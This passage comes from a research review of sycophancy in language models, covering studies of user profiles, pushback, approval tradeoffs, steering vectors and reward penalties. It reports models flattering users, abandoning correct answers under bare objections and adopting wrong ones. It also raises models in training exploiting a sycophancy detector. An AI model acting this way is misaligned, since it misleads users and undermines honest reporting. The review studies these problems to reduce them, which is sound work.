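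The same problem could arise if a developer asked a language model to turn "more supportive" into a reward. A person might mean "be patient with my questions", while the model rewards answers that agree with them. "Supportive" is a soft attribute, and how the model interprets it affects whether the answer is true.

### Can remembered critiques make a model more agreeable?

A system that remembers critiques spares users from repeating them, but giving a model information about a user can make it more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest the person had done anything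 wrong.

Each model answered without background information, with a student's past conversations, and with a short profile summarising those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without background | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
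| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may affect agreement more than the information about the user does. Some models also became more agreeable when given unrelated conversations with no information about the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

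Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and measured only inappropriate agreement. A one-paragraph profile placed directly before the user's message raised such agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase across models ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the profile and the claim. The profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated it from the message.

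These profiles described people, whereas a record of critiques might contain only "brief in emails, formal with landlords". Such a record gives a model less information about the user's beliefs or self-image, so it may do less harm, though neither study tested one. The risk would grow if the system summarised critiques as traits, for example by turning "less negative" into "this user dislikes bad news".

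Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding user profiles when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. A system that stores critiques could withhold only some of them. When a tenant asks whether rent is due, it could apply the tenant's critiques about length and tone and leave out the rest.

### What if the critique is wrong?

Following a mistaken critique is a form of deference. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the tenant that rent is still due, and the tenant replies "less negative". The assistant could respond by softening its tone and keeping the answer, or by changing the answer and saying that the tenant can probably stop paying.

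Casual pushback often makes trained models change correct answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply gave no reason and suggested no alternative.

The researchers measured how firmly a model held each answer by how much more probable the answer was than a wrong option, then divided the correct answers into five groups by firmness. Models with only pre-training mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

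Naming a wrong answer swayed the models even more. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", and B was wrong, the trained models switched to B 61–100% of the time. When the same sentence came before the model had answered, they chose B only 12–52% of the time. In several families, the models switched almost as often on firm answers as on uncertain ones. Qwen2.5 was an exception and switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

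These results concern small models that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may resist pushback better. But a critique, like pushback, comes from a user who has seen an answer and wants it changed.

Yao and colleagues also help explain why researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Models already tended to follow a claim in the original question after pre-training, but the tendency to give way to a bare objection appeared later, by the end of fine-tuning on example answers and before preference training. Preference training then reduced this second tendency in the Tülu 3 family and increased it further in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues found that pre-trained models also gave up many correct answers, but the simulated users in their study went on to offer arguments and citations.

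Training on critiques could strengthen this habit, because nearly every example would pair a user's objection with a changed answer. Hindsight self-distillation could even teach the model to make the mistake in its first answer, before anyone objects. If the tenant wrongly insists that no rent is due and the model agrees, training makes the correct answer less likely the next time someone asks.

One possible safeguard is to train on conversations in which the user is wrong and the assistant politely keeps its answer. The C3PO method described earlier used unchanged answers to stop feedback from spreading to unrelated requests, and similar examples could teach a model which critiques to follow. Someone would still have to decide which critiques were mistaken, and a model that already gives in too easily would be a poor judge.

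### Can users ask for "less flattering"?

Users can ask for less flattery only if they notice it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models even though the models distorted their judgement. According to Stanford (2026), participants in the study rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. One reason may be that the sycophantic answers rarely told users they were "right" and instead supported them in neutral, academic language. A critique such as "less flattering" might remove compliments from these answers but leave the agreement.

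People can recognise sycophancy in some settings. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. They noticed uncritical agreement as well as fawning. But they were answering a questionnaire about sycophancy, which may have drawn their attention to behaviour they would not have mentioned unprompted.

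#### The cost in user approval

Prompt instructions can reduce sycophancy considerably. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often it agreed with users' opinions about language technology. It also measured the model's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers.

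| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The objective instructions were more detailed than "less flattering". They told the model to point out flaws in the user's reasoning and to keep its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. A short critique that mentions only flattery may not have the same effect.

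Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy with one version of the model, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, including a mildly sycophantic one, and as less trustworthy than the model without special instructions. But the version people used made no significant difference to the quality of their final emails or to how often they changed their opinions.

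In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. These people were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often valued its objectivity.

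A "less flattering" control could therefore serve a large minority of users without changing the default for everyone. But a company that judged the control by user satisfaction alone might remove a version that was working as intended. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had the same weakness.

#### Subtracting a sycophancy vector

Developers can also reduce sycophancy with a steering vector. Yang and colleagues built one by comparing a model's activations on answers that agreed with a user's opinion and on answers that disagreed. They tested it on 20 prompts containing plausible but mistaken beliefs, and a language model scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

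| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Subtracting the vector lowered the sycophancy scores of all three models, but with only 20 prompts, the drop was clear only for OLMo 3. The answers stayed coherent, with coherence scores falling by at most 3 points out of 100. In the other two models, adding the vector had a much larger effect than subtracting it, perhaps because their sycophancy scores were already low and had less room to fall.

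Every prompt contained a mistaken belief, so the test could not measure whether the steered models also began to reject correct beliefs. A model that disagreed with everyone would score very well on this test but be useless to users. Other side effects of steering, such as weaker performance on unrelated tasks, could also outweigh the benefit.

#### Penalising only false agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective remedy for use during training. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief:

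corrected reward = r − λA.

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, the reward model scored agreeing answers 0.5 higher, so λ = 0.5 would cancel the advantage. After RLHF, the model would still agree with the tenant 30% of the time, as it did before training. Lowering that rate would require a larger penalty.

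They prove that, in the idealised version of RLHF, this is the smallest change that prevents sycophancy from increasing. They did not test the change in full training, but earlier researchers found that a similar penalty helped when a system chose the best of several answers.

The penalty acts like a permanent critique, "less agreement with false beliefs", and doesn't depend on users noticing the problem. But the developer needs a detector that can identify when the user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Endorsement is hard to detect when an answer agrees by leaving out an objection, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

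### How could researchers test critiques directly?

The closest experiments did not measure whether models stopped agreeing with users' mistakes. Jin and colleagues measured which answers people would prefer. The judge in Kleine Buening and colleagues' personalisation experiments ignored accuracy, so a model that learned from their simulated user to stop saying "Good question" may still agree with mistakes.

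Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people for a thumbs rating, a comparison and a critique of the same answers. They would then train three copies of one model, each on one kind of feedback, and measure how often each copy agreed with true and false claims. They would need to start from a model that was not already highly sycophantic and keep conventional reward models out of the critique training. They could repeat the critique training without requests such as "more supportive" and "less negative" to see whether any remaining sycophancy came from those requests or from the starting model.
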